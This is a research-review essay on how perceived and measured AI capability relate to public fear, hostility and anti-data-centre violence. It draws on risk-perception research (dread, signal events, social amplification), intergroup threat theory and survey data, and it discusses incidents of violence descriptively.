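# How perceived and actual AI capability drive public fear and conflict

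## The terms, and three explanations of public fear

Public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) includes worries about lost jobs, false information, misuse by other people and, at the extreme, human extinction. In 2026, a few people in the United States turned to violence over AI. It is less clear how closely the fear matches what AI systems can do, because people respond to what they believe the systems can do, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

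In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to haggle over books, hats and balls. The training didn't reward the bots for keeping to English, and they drifted into a shorthand. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian channel Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The researchers had only adjusted the experiment, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but other outlets reported that Facebook had stopped it out of fear.

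Seven years later the polling company Gallup asked nearly 4,000 US adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, and 36% said yes. Gallup then named six kinds of product, including navigation apps, streaming services and online shops. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 99% had used at least one, and that half of those who had first answered no had used five or six. Gallup's list is broad enough to include weather apps, but these products shape what people watch, buy and read. People had largely overlooked software used in nearly every household, even though a bargaining exercise had caused alarm.

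### From capability to action

The path from what an AI system can do to an attack on a data centre where such systems run has five stages: measured capability, perceived capability, perceived threat, hostility and destructive collective action. Researchers measure each stage with a different instrument.

**Measured capability** is what an AI system does on tests or real tasks under stated conditions. It is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored problems. Benchmarks rank models but do not show how much more the better one could do in the world. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to make the scale meaningful by relating it to human working time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on each task, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a human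 needed. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It also calls its figures above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. It is therefore hard to judge whether fear has outpaced capability or lagged behind it, because capability is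 changing and the measurements are imprecise.

**Perceived capability** is what people believe AI can do now or will soon be able to do. Surveys can measure this directly, but many of the best-known poll questions measure something else. In an AP-NORC Center poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% expressed concern about a potential threat to human survival. The first question measures opinion about pace and the second measures worry, and a person could give either answer with an accurate or a very mistaken idea of what today's systems can do.

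**Perceived threat** is the belief that AI, or those who build it, may harm oneself or one's group. Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, distinguish it from a generally negative attitude, because someone may think AI is unreliable or unfair without expecting to lose anything by it. Researchers measure perceived threat with questionnaires and combine the answers into a score. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), tested on 891 people, asks about four classes of AI function in a specific setting, such as lending, hiring or medical treatment, because people may fear AI in one role and accept it in another.

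Psychologists who study relations between human groups distinguish two kinds of perceived threat. A *realistic threat* is to safety, jobs, resources or power. A *symbolic threat* is to a group's values, identity or distinctiveness; studies of robots usually call it identity threat. An illustrator who expects to lose commissions to an image generator perceives a realistic threat. If she also feels that machine-made pictures diminish what it means to be an artist, that is a symbolic threat, and the two can overlap.

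In *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory*, Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili (2018) point out that a questionnaire item such as whether a minority has "more economic power than they deserve" may pick up prejudice a person already holds. A question on whether AI is taking work that belongs to people could likewise measure dislike of AI rather than perceived threat. Danbold and Huo (2022) criticize many symbolic-threat items for covering only whether two groups differ now, when people also care whether the difference will grow. Because AI changes every few months, expected differences may matter more than current ones.

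**Hostility** is a lasting attitude of wanting to see a target obstructed or harmed. It differs from fear, in which a person expects harm and may only want to escape it, and from anger, which requires someone to blame. Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, argue that perceived threats often cause both fear and anger and commonly lead to aggression or discrimination, but that under some conditions they lead to productive attempts to settle a conflict. People can also be concerned about something without being hostile to it. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted AI development slowed, not stopped.

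Researchers measure hostility between groups by asking, for example, whether a respondent would accept a member of the other group as a neighbour or a boss. Support for violence is closer to actual behaviour, and far fewer people express it. PRRI (2026), a US polling institute, found that very few Americans support hostile and violent actions by their political allies. That survey asked about politics in general, so it gives only a rough sense of how common support for violence over AI might be.

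**Destructive collective action** means threats, sabotage or violence by a group, or by individuals who act in its name. It excludes lawful protest. Conflict theorists distinguish a *preemptive attack*, which people make because they expect to be attacked soon, from a *preventive attack*, which they make because they expect the other side to grow stronger. Someone who attacks an AI laboratory today because they fear what its models will be in five years is making a preventive attack.

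Here the measure is a count of incidents. In Just Security, researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative describe a system for monitoring political violence across the United States in real time, built partly to find out whether public worry about violence matches the actual risk. Counts of online threats are harder to interpret, because most threatening posts do not lead to violence and a count does not show which ones will. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports that the Soufan Center, a security research group, found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the wider discussion.

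### Why the links can come apart

Even if one link in this sequence is strong, the next link, or the overall link between the first and last steps, may be weak. Suppose perceived capability correlates with perceived threat at 0.7, and perceived threat with hostility at 0.7, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between perceived capability and hostility could then be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If each step influences only the next, and does so linearly, the correlations multiply. Four links of 0.5 each, a respectable correlation in social science, would then produce a correlation of only about 0.06 between measured capability and destructive action.

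Growing opposition to local data centres in the US does not seem to come from a darker view of AI in general. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the share of US adults opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in June and July 2026. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years was 42% and then 39%, a difference within the margin of error. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users, yet 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre.

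Hostility turns into violence even more rarely. In April 2026 a man fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre project, and left a note opposing data centres. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) notes that many of Gibson's constituents vocally opposed the project but only one took violent action. A worry shared by nearly three in four poll respondents cannot by itself explain the shooting.

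### Whom or what people blame

Hostility also needs a target, which may be AI infrastructure or the people who build or approve AI. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, lists data centres, energy grids and research centres among the sites that anti-technology attackers have chosen. It also notes threats against researchers and chief executives. In May, The Soufan Center (2026) reported a rise in direct threats against policymakers and individuals whom opponents see as driving the technology, although sabotage of data centres remained the most frequent threat online. Local officials are easier to reach than any of these targets. A July briefing from The Soufan Center (2026) reported that a Michigan township treasurer resigned in May, citing death threats, during construction of a contested data centre.

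Other social groups are a less obvious target. Makashvili and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed national problems, including economic hardship, on groups they already found threatening. That research was about immigrants and minorities and did not involve AI. But if automation eliminated jobs in a town and residents blamed newcomers, a count of anti-AI incidents would miss the resulting hostility.

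### Three explanations

According to the **capability explanation**, fear grows because AI systems can do more. People can notice this without reading benchmark results, because they use the systems at work and watch colleagues use them, and some of the resulting fear may be reasonable. Similarly, some of the studies of human groups that Makashvili and colleagues review found that real conditions, such as a poor economy, worsen attitudes to outsiders. If the explanation is right, fear should rise over the years as measured capability rises, and rise most after the steepest gains. A long period of rapid progress without a rise in fear would be strong evidence against it. Views of AI stayed steady in the Annenberg surveys, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because four months is a short time. Repeated polls such as the Pew Research Center's are a fairer test.

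According to the **perception explanation**, signal events, media coverage, company claims and the human likeness of machines increase fear partly independently of measured capability. A *signal event* alarms people because of what they think it means for the future, regardless of how much direct harm it does. The Facebook bots were one, and Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was another. Agents there appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and the posts became international news. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to check whether humans were directing the agents. The agents' software activates them on a regular cycle, so irregular posting suggests human direction. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes began with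 a clearly autonomous account. Timing is indirect evidence, but one observation supports the method. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again, the irregular accounts came back first, as expected if people were running them by hand.

In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue that sensational coverage exaggerates what AI can do and that many people confuse AI with robots. Two of the three work for a company that sells AI assurance, one of the remedies they propose. Their argument is also dated, because they gave talk of imminent human-level AI as an example of exaggeration and capabilities have risen a great deal since.

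The perception explanation predicts that fear will change when beliefs change and the system stays the same. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) reports a small trial of this kind. After a lesson on the limits of ChatGPT, 20 students' average score for realistic threat fell from 4.17 to 3.73, and their identity-threat score also fell. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the students may have guessed what the teachers hoped to hear. If larger experiments with a comparison group changed people's beliefs but not their fear, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

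According to the **grievance explanation**, hostility comes more from distrust, local burdens and lack of a say in decisions than from AI's capability. A household can object to a data centre's demand for electricity and water without having any opinion about the models it runs. If this explanation is right, hostility should be strongest where people bear the burdens or have no say, and it should ease when they gain a say, even while AI keeps improving.

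One version of it, that opponents are mostly neighbours with something to lose, already looks doubtful. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI laboratories, in which only a small fraction of data centre opponents lived near one. The finding is weaker than it sounds because few Americans of any opinion live near a data centre. A better test would compare the rate of opposition among neighbours with the rate elsewhere. The poll also found only 34% opposed to a data centre near their home, far below the 61% Annenberg found opposed to one "in their area" at about the same time. The gap suggests that such figures depend heavily on the pollster's wording and sample. Distrust of companies and officials, or anger at paying for a future they did not choose, could still lead people who live far from any site to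 oppose data centres.

All three explanations can be partly true, because they may apply to different steps. Capability might set the long-run level of fear, while signal events determine when it jumps and grievances determine whom people blame. These causes can also reinforce one another. Better models attract investment, which pays for data centres, which in turn cause local disputes about power and water. A resident in such a dispute may never have used the models, but gains in capability may still have helped cause it.

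## How a small advance can cause great alarm, according to risk perception research

The perception explanation must account for why two chatbots drifting into shorthand could alarm people more than software they use every day. Psychologists began studying a similar puzzle in the 1970s, when many Americans thought nuclear power was at least as dangerous as cars, although cars killed far more people.

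### How people rate hazards

*Rating the Risks*, by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes the basic method, which later researchers called the psychometric paradigm. Three groups of lay people and a group of experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations and power mowers to handguns and nuclear power. The lay groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation) and members of the Active Club. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item 20 times as risky got a 200.

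The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. The club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

Perhaps both groups were estimating deaths, and lay people did so less accurately. To check, the three psychologists found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these figures so closely that they seemed to take "risk" to mean yearly deaths. Lay people's ratings were only moderately related to the figures.

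One reason was that lay people were also thinking about disastrous years. When asked about such a year for nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. An official US study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The comparison is a little unfair to the public because "prompt" excludes later cancer deaths, but that exclusion alone can't easily explain such a wide gap.

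Disasters mattered little for most of the other hazards, so the researchers also had people rate all 30 on nine qualities. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* lists them: whether those at risk chose the hazard, how soon the harm follows, how well those at risk understand it, how well science understands it, how much control people have, how new the hazard is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people take it calmly or dread it, and how severe the consequences are. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful, so radiation alone can't explain the fear of nuclear power.

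Many of the nine qualities went together. People usually thought that risks they chose were also well understood and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores, and found two:

- **Dread** is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which the literature usually calls "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

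Later studies repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Dread was the factor that best explained lay people's judgments. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings of students and League members almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings.

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found the same two dimensions when they averaged 382 people's answers about 24 hazards, nine of them new to the list and tied to current worries such as global warming and fake news. Individual answers gave the dimensions only modest support. The dimensions are therefore better at explaining why the public fears one technology more than another than at explaining why some people are terrified of a technology and others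 are not. Those individual differences matter more for understanding violence, because so few people commit it.

### Where AI falls on such scales

AI was not among the original 30 items, but several recent studies have adapted the method. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to regard humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood within ten years, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

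| Average rating | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public expected less from AI than the experts did but saw more risk in it. This counts against the simplest form of the capability explanation, in which people fear AI because they think it can do a great deal. Among the public, the correlation between a person's average ratings for likelihood and risk was only 0.21, so each accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the other. The test is rough, because the 71 developments include both welcome and alarming ones, and a person who expects AI to create jobs has no reason to feel more at risk. The experts were also younger and mostly men, and the researchers recruited them largely through their own networks and lists of published authors, so expertise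 may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

The negative correlation between ratings of risk and benefit was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found the same pattern for hazards in general. People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is useless, even though the most dangerous technologies are often very useful. A general feeling for or against AI could produce both ratings.

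Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults about 17 tasks. Participants rated how risky an error would be and how much of the work they would give to AI, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). The average share for AI was 67 for searching for information and 22 for delivering a court judgment. Michel and Siegrist report that perceived risk lowered the preferred share for AI, but it leaves much of the preference unexplained. Participants gave an error in medical diagnosis a risk score of 72 and an error in composing a song only 25, yet they wanted AI to do 33% of the work in both cases. Across all 17 tasks, the correlation between average perceived risk and average preferred share works out to only about −0.3. A bad song hurts nobody, so reluctance to let AI compose one may come from doubt that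 machines can judge music, or from something closer to symbolic threat.

Neither survey used all nine of the original scales, so neither shows how closely perceptions of AI match those of nuclear power. Other findings suggest that the match is poor. If people feared AI mainly because it is new, their fear should fade with use. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found no improvement in attitudes between US surveys in 2024 and 2025, even as more Americans took up AI applications. However, a year is a short time, and AI changed during that year, which may have kept it unfamiliar. Respondents' strongest concern was about unintended consequences, which fits both dimensions.

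Fear of catastrophe also seems to dominate public views of AI less than it did views of nuclear reactors. University of Zurich researchers Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that participants worried more about AI's present harms than about catastrophe, even after reading alarming headlines. People who fear AI are often thinking of something ordinary, such as a biased decision or a false news story.

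### Signal events

Ratings of this kind describe a standing attitude but don't explain a sudden jump in alarm. Researchers explain such jumps with the idea of signal value, which *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) credits to Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). An event has high signal value if people take it to mean that a new risk has appeared, or that an old one is worse than they thought. A train crash can kill many people and have little effect beyond the victims' families and friends, because everybody already knows that trains sometimes crash. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause wide alarm without killing anybody if it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the system. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which probably killed no one through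 radiation but increased public opposition to nuclear power. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, also alarmed many Americans without harming anyone.

Events other than accidents can also act as signals. According to Kasperson and colleagues, when an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding something, and when scientists disagree, people may conclude that the experts do not understand the hazard. Even reassurance can backfire. For example, when regulators announce that a contaminant is much less dangerous than other everyday risks, some people take this to mean that the regulators do not care who gets hurt.

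Every item on that list has a counterpart in AI. Researchers resign from laboratories over safety, experts publicly disagree about the risk of extinction, and companies respond to worries by pointing to benefits. Each of these events can change what people think about the competence and honesty of AI developers without changing what any model can do.

### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson and colleagues set signal events within a larger framework, the social amplification of risk. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause strong public reactions with large economic and political consequences. The name of this two-stage process comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens or weakens parts of it and sends it on.

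In the first, information about an event travels through what the framework calls amplification stations. These include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. Each station selects some of the incoming information, interprets it using rules of thumb, attaches values to it, checks the result against the views of peers and passes on a new message. Four features of the information make amplification more likely: volume, open dispute about the facts, drama and symbolic associations. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days was dramatic and raised fear around the world. A large volume of coverage can increase fear even when the coverage is accurate and balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel frightening ones.

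The Facebook chatbots fit this first stage well, because news outlets added the claim that the company had been afraid.

In the second stage, society responds. People judge what the event means for the future, political groups take it up, and places or products acquire a stigma. Customers, voters and officials then act, and their actions have secondary effects such as lost sales, lower property values, new rules, higher insurance costs, protest, sabotage and terrorism. Other people notice these effects and react, so the consequences spread. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of a contaminated cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. The Three Mile Island accident ruined the utility that owned the plant and brought stricter rules for the whole nuclear industry.

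The response can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. As early as 1988, Kasperson and colleagues also regarded sabotage as a possible result of amplification. They imagined an accident at a waste site giving an opponent or an unhappy worker the idea of causing another one deliberately, but offered no evidence that this had happened. Their framework does not explain why so few opponents turn to sabotage.

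Later work examines some of the steps in risk amplification. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which perceived risk grew as a message on a controversial topic passed along a chain of people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI news articles containing at least one word evoking danger or warning rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. Public concern about AI jumped in the same period. However, ChatGPT also gave journalists a more capable system to write about, and more warnings may have been appropriate, which weakens the increase as evidence of amplification.

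Social media adds stations that did not exist in 1988. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) applies the framework to a change in the social network X's terms of service. Privacy complaints that began in particular communities became a crisis for the whole platform. X itself acted as a station, because people used the platform to spread their complaints about it.

The opposite of amplification is attenuation, in which society reacts less than the technical risk warrants. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. AI may belong partly in this group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own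 lives. A theory that allows both amplification and attenuation can explain nearly any reaction after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, calling their framework "fledgling" and leaving open whether it would ever predict which risks cause controversy. There is even less evidence about AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, found many studies of how people perceive the risks but little systematic research on how those perceptions form.

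### Two examples in numbers

A small event can logically justify a large change in belief. Suppose a bookkeeper thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will take her job within ten years. She then sees an AI system reconcile a messy set of accounts, a task she had thought was safe. She estimates that the chance of seeing this was 80% if her job is going to disappear and 10% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should now put the chance of losing her job at about 30%.

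Of 1,000 bookkeepers in her position, 50 would lose their jobs, and 40 of those 50 would see such a demonstration. Of the 950 who would keep their jobs, 95 would see one too. So 40 of the 135 bookkeepers who see a demonstration, or about 30%, would lose their jobs. The same calculation is quicker in odds. Her odds of losing her job start at 1 to 19, and the demonstration multiplies them by eight, to 8 to 19, which is again about 30%. Both calculations use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

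Her estimate has risen sixfold, though the new system might be only slightly better than the last one. The increase depends on how well the demonstration distinguishes between the two possible futures, in other words its signal value, and not on the size of the technical advance.

The example also shows how amplification can mislead people. If she hears about the same demonstration again from a colleague and treats it as fresh evidence of equal weight, her estimate rises to 77%, although she has learned nothing new. Selective reporting can also mislead her. Journalists look for impressive successes and seldom report that a system failed at bookkeeping, so she might well have seen such a story even if her job were safe. If the chance of that is 40% rather than 10%, the demonstration only doubles her odds, and her estimate should rise to just under 10%. A person who reacts strongly to AI news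 may therefore be reasoning correctly from a mistaken idea of how the news reached her.

As a second example, suppose people succeed at a task half the time, and an AI system improves from 45% to 55%. An employer who pays the same for either and wants the best results would give all the work to people before the improvement and all of it to the machine afterwards. An equal gain from 20% to 30% would not change the employer's choice. A steady improvement in measured capability can therefore have almost no effect on employment for years and then a sudden one. A worker who becomes alarmed when the system overtakes people is responding to a real change in her position.

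Real employers would switch less abruptly, because they have to consider liability and the cost of reorganising. They could also give the work to a much cheaper machine well before it reached 50%. A headline announcing that AI has overtaken humans may be based on weak evidence. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 55% has a standard error of about five points, so a system no better than people could easily get it by luck. Rank also matters more for some fears than for others. It can decide who gets the work, but the danger from an AI system that helps criminals depends on what it enables them to do, whether or not a human expert could do it better. Researchers have used robots to test whether people feel more threatened when a machine overtakes them.

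### Are such reactions irrational?

Many writers treat alarm about AI as a mistake that education would cure. Hilliard and co-authors write of "mass hysteria around robot-induced doomsday" and consider poor knowledge of AI one of its main causes. They conclude that the threat is low, citing forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. AI experts put it at 3%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%.

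The usual technical definition of risk multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do, so even an unlikely event can be a large risk. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction equals an expected 240 million deaths, and a 0.38% chance equals about 30 million. The forecasts are open to doubt, since nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, but for someone who accepts them, fear is consistent with this definition.

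A broader defence of lay judgment is that the technical definition of risk is too narrow. It treats a hazard that kills one person every day as equal to one that kills 365 people on a single day each year. Kasperson and colleagues object that it ignores things people have good reason to care about, such as whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it and who bears the harm. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European Food Safety Authority review, counts unfairness and danger to future generations as parts of dread. A man may accept the risks of mountain climbing but object to a much smaller risk that a company imposes on him for its own profit, and death rates cannot show that this judgment about fairness is wrong.

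If so, the grievance explanation is less separate from fear of AI than it first appears, because people find a hazard more frightening when they lack control over it. Noetel (2026) reports that nine in ten respondents to an Australian survey said they would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits and incident reporting. Audits and reporting barely change a model's abilities, but they give outsiders more power over how companies use it. However, people can easily say they would trust AI more, and the survey did not test whether anyone's fear fell once such rules were in place.

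*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* proposes that dread may also have been useful in human evolution. A small band can replace 20 members lost one by one over many years, but it may die out if it loses them all in a day. Fear inherited from such conditions could still be a poor guide to modern policy. The same paper notes that public fear of nuclear power probably makes energy harder to supply, and that the United States greatly increased homeland security spending after the 2001 attacks while efforts to reduce more common dangers needed money.

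These defences justify people's values better than their factual beliefs. Giving extra weight to catastrophe is a reasonable preference, but evidence can show that people are wrong to expect 100,000 deaths from a bad year of nuclear power, or to believe that Facebook's chatbots had frightened their makers.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and colleagues argue that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to, a theory they call **cultural cognition**. People who favour free markets and established authority tend to play down industrial hazards, while those who favour equality and collective action tend to take them seriously. In a 2009 study of nanotechnology, which few participants knew much about, Kahan's team found that balanced information made people with different values disagree more about its risks. In 2012 they reported that Americans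 with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were the most divided over climate change. Kahan argues that this can be rational for the individual, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose him friends. If he is right, teaching people about AI would not reliably calm them, and could divide them.

Cultural cognition does not yet explain much of the fear of AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that opinions of AI were less politicized than opinions of climate science or of science in general. Opinions of AI could still divide along political lines. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* links political views to reluctance about AI in tasks with serious consequences, and examines whether dread widens this political gap.

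A last criticism, which the anthropologist Steve Rayner raised soon after the framework appeared, is of the word "amplification". An amplifier makes an existing signal louder, so the metaphor implies that there is a correct level of risk, presumably the experts' level, which the public distorts. Kasperson and colleagues had tried to answer this objection in advance by writing that there is no such thing as "true" risk and "distorted" risk. Yet they began by asking why hazards that experts think minor cause great concern, and that question makes sense only with the expert assessment as a baseline.

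Researchers could at least compare public fear of reactors and X-rays with a baseline of yearly deaths. For AI, the two groups of forecasters whom Hilliard and co-authors cite differ by a factor of eight on extinction, so the same level of public fear could count as amplified by one group's estimate and attenuated by the other's. Measured capability is a firmer baseline, but only for checking whether people are right about what a system does on a given task. It does not establish how much they should fear a system they understand correctly.

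## How a feeling of threat becomes an attack, according to theories of conflict

Research on risk perception can explain why people become alarmed, but not why a few of them attack something instead of moving away, writing to a councillor or no longer reading the news. Psychologists who study hostile groups and political scientists who study war have worked on this question for decades. Strength plays a large part in their theories, which hold that people are more willing to attack when they think their own side is strong enough to win, or when they fear that the other side soon will be.

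### Competition and perceived threat

Meleady and Hodson (2022) summarise one of the earliest accounts, realistic group conflict theory, in *Reductions in perceived COVID-19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme*. When two groups feel that they are competing for something finite, such as money, political power or status, each group's success threatens the other's well-being, and prejudice follows. The groups need not have disliked each other beforehand. Applied to AI, the theory predicts the most hostility among people who expect machines to take their work or data centres to take their electricity, and less hostility once that competition ends.

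Explanations based on material interests have more trouble with people who have nothing material at stake. Intergroup threat theory, developed by Walter Stephan, Cookie White Stephan and colleagues, adds symbolic threats to realistic ones and treats the perception of threat as the cause of hostility. In Stephan and Stephan's account, personality, existing dislikes, past relations between the groups and the immediate situation all affect how readily people perceive a threat. People who perceive one think less clearly and expect worse of the other group. If they act on this, the other group may retaliate, which gives them a better reason to feel threatened. The theory defines realistic threat broadly enough to include frustration, embarrassment and feeling inept, so it would cover a translator who feels slow beside a machine even if her job were safe.

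In the theory, a mistaken perception matters as much as an accurate one, because people act on what they believe. Makashvili and colleagues cite a German study in which the perceived proportion of immigrants predicted negative attitudes towards them, but the actual proportion did not. In their own experiment, they gave 589 students in Georgia a newspaper-style article about the "Abirians", a people the researchers had invented. One version said that the United Nations planned to settle the Abirians in Georgia, where they would compete for jobs and might spread hepatitis C. Another described the same plan but emphasised their foreign religion and their support for same-sex marriage. A third described them neutrally.

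Participants rated their reluctance to accept an Abirian as a spouse, a boss or a child's teacher on a five-point scale. Readers of the two threatening articles averaged 3.39 and 3.47, and readers of the neutral one averaged 2.82. Part of the gap may be a reaction to the prospect of any newcomers, threatening or not, since the neutral article did not mention resettlement. Reluctance to marry someone is also very different from attacking them, and neither theory does much to explain when people go from one to the other.

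### Why anger leads to attack more readily than fear

One way to explain how a perceived threat leads to an attack is to look at the emotion it causes. Meleady and Hodson describe a model by the psychologists Catherine Cottrell and Steven Neuberg, in which each kind of threat causes a particular emotion and response. In this model, a threat to a group's resources makes people angry, and they confront whoever is in the way. A threat to physical safety makes them afraid, and they try to escape. Physical or moral contamination disgusts them, and they reject or avoid its source.

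Intergroup emotions theory explains how such feelings arise in people whom nobody has harmed personally. In *Intergroup Emotions Theory*, Mackie and Smith (2018) write that people who identify with a group judge an event by what it means for that group, and feel an emotion that prepares them for a particular kind of action. The same person can therefore react differently depending on which group is in mind. In one experiment, students in Colorado read about a proposal to raise tuition fees for students from other states. They were angrier when thinking of themselves as students than as Colorado residents. Similarly, a programmer who owns shares in her firm might welcome an AI tool when she thinks of herself as a shareholder, but resent it when she thinks of herself as a programmer.

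According to the theory, people tend to feel anger when they think an outsider has wronged their group and the group has the means to respond. They tend to feel fear when they see their group as weak, uncertain or without control. In three studies, Mackie and two colleagues found that people who thought their group was strong were more likely to be angry at another group and to want to act against it. They also found that anger accounted for the link between perceived strength and the wish to act.

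An attack can also relieve anger, but not fear. Mackie and Smith report experiments in which people believed that another group had attacked or insulted theirs. Retaliating made frightened people more afraid. Among angry people, successful retaliation lowered average anger from 4.0 to 3.0 on the researchers' scale, while unsuccessful retaliation raised it from 4.2 to 5.0. If this holds outside the laboratory, a failed campaign against a data centre could leave the campaigners angrier than before.

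Kauff, Asbrock and colleagues (2017) looked for the same distinction in a telephone survey of 1,587 German adults, reported in *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them*. Lasting anger at Turks in Germany predicted agreement with statements such as "If a Turk insults me, I might hit him". Both lasting anger and lasting fear predicted avoidance, such as not sitting next to a Turk on a bus. Fear had a modest correlation with aggression (0.22), but it did not predict aggression once the researchers took anger into account. The two emotions often occurred together (a correlation of 0.58), so a poll that measures only fear may pick up some readiness for aggression that comes from anger. The survey measured each lasting emotion with a single question and cannot show what caused what.

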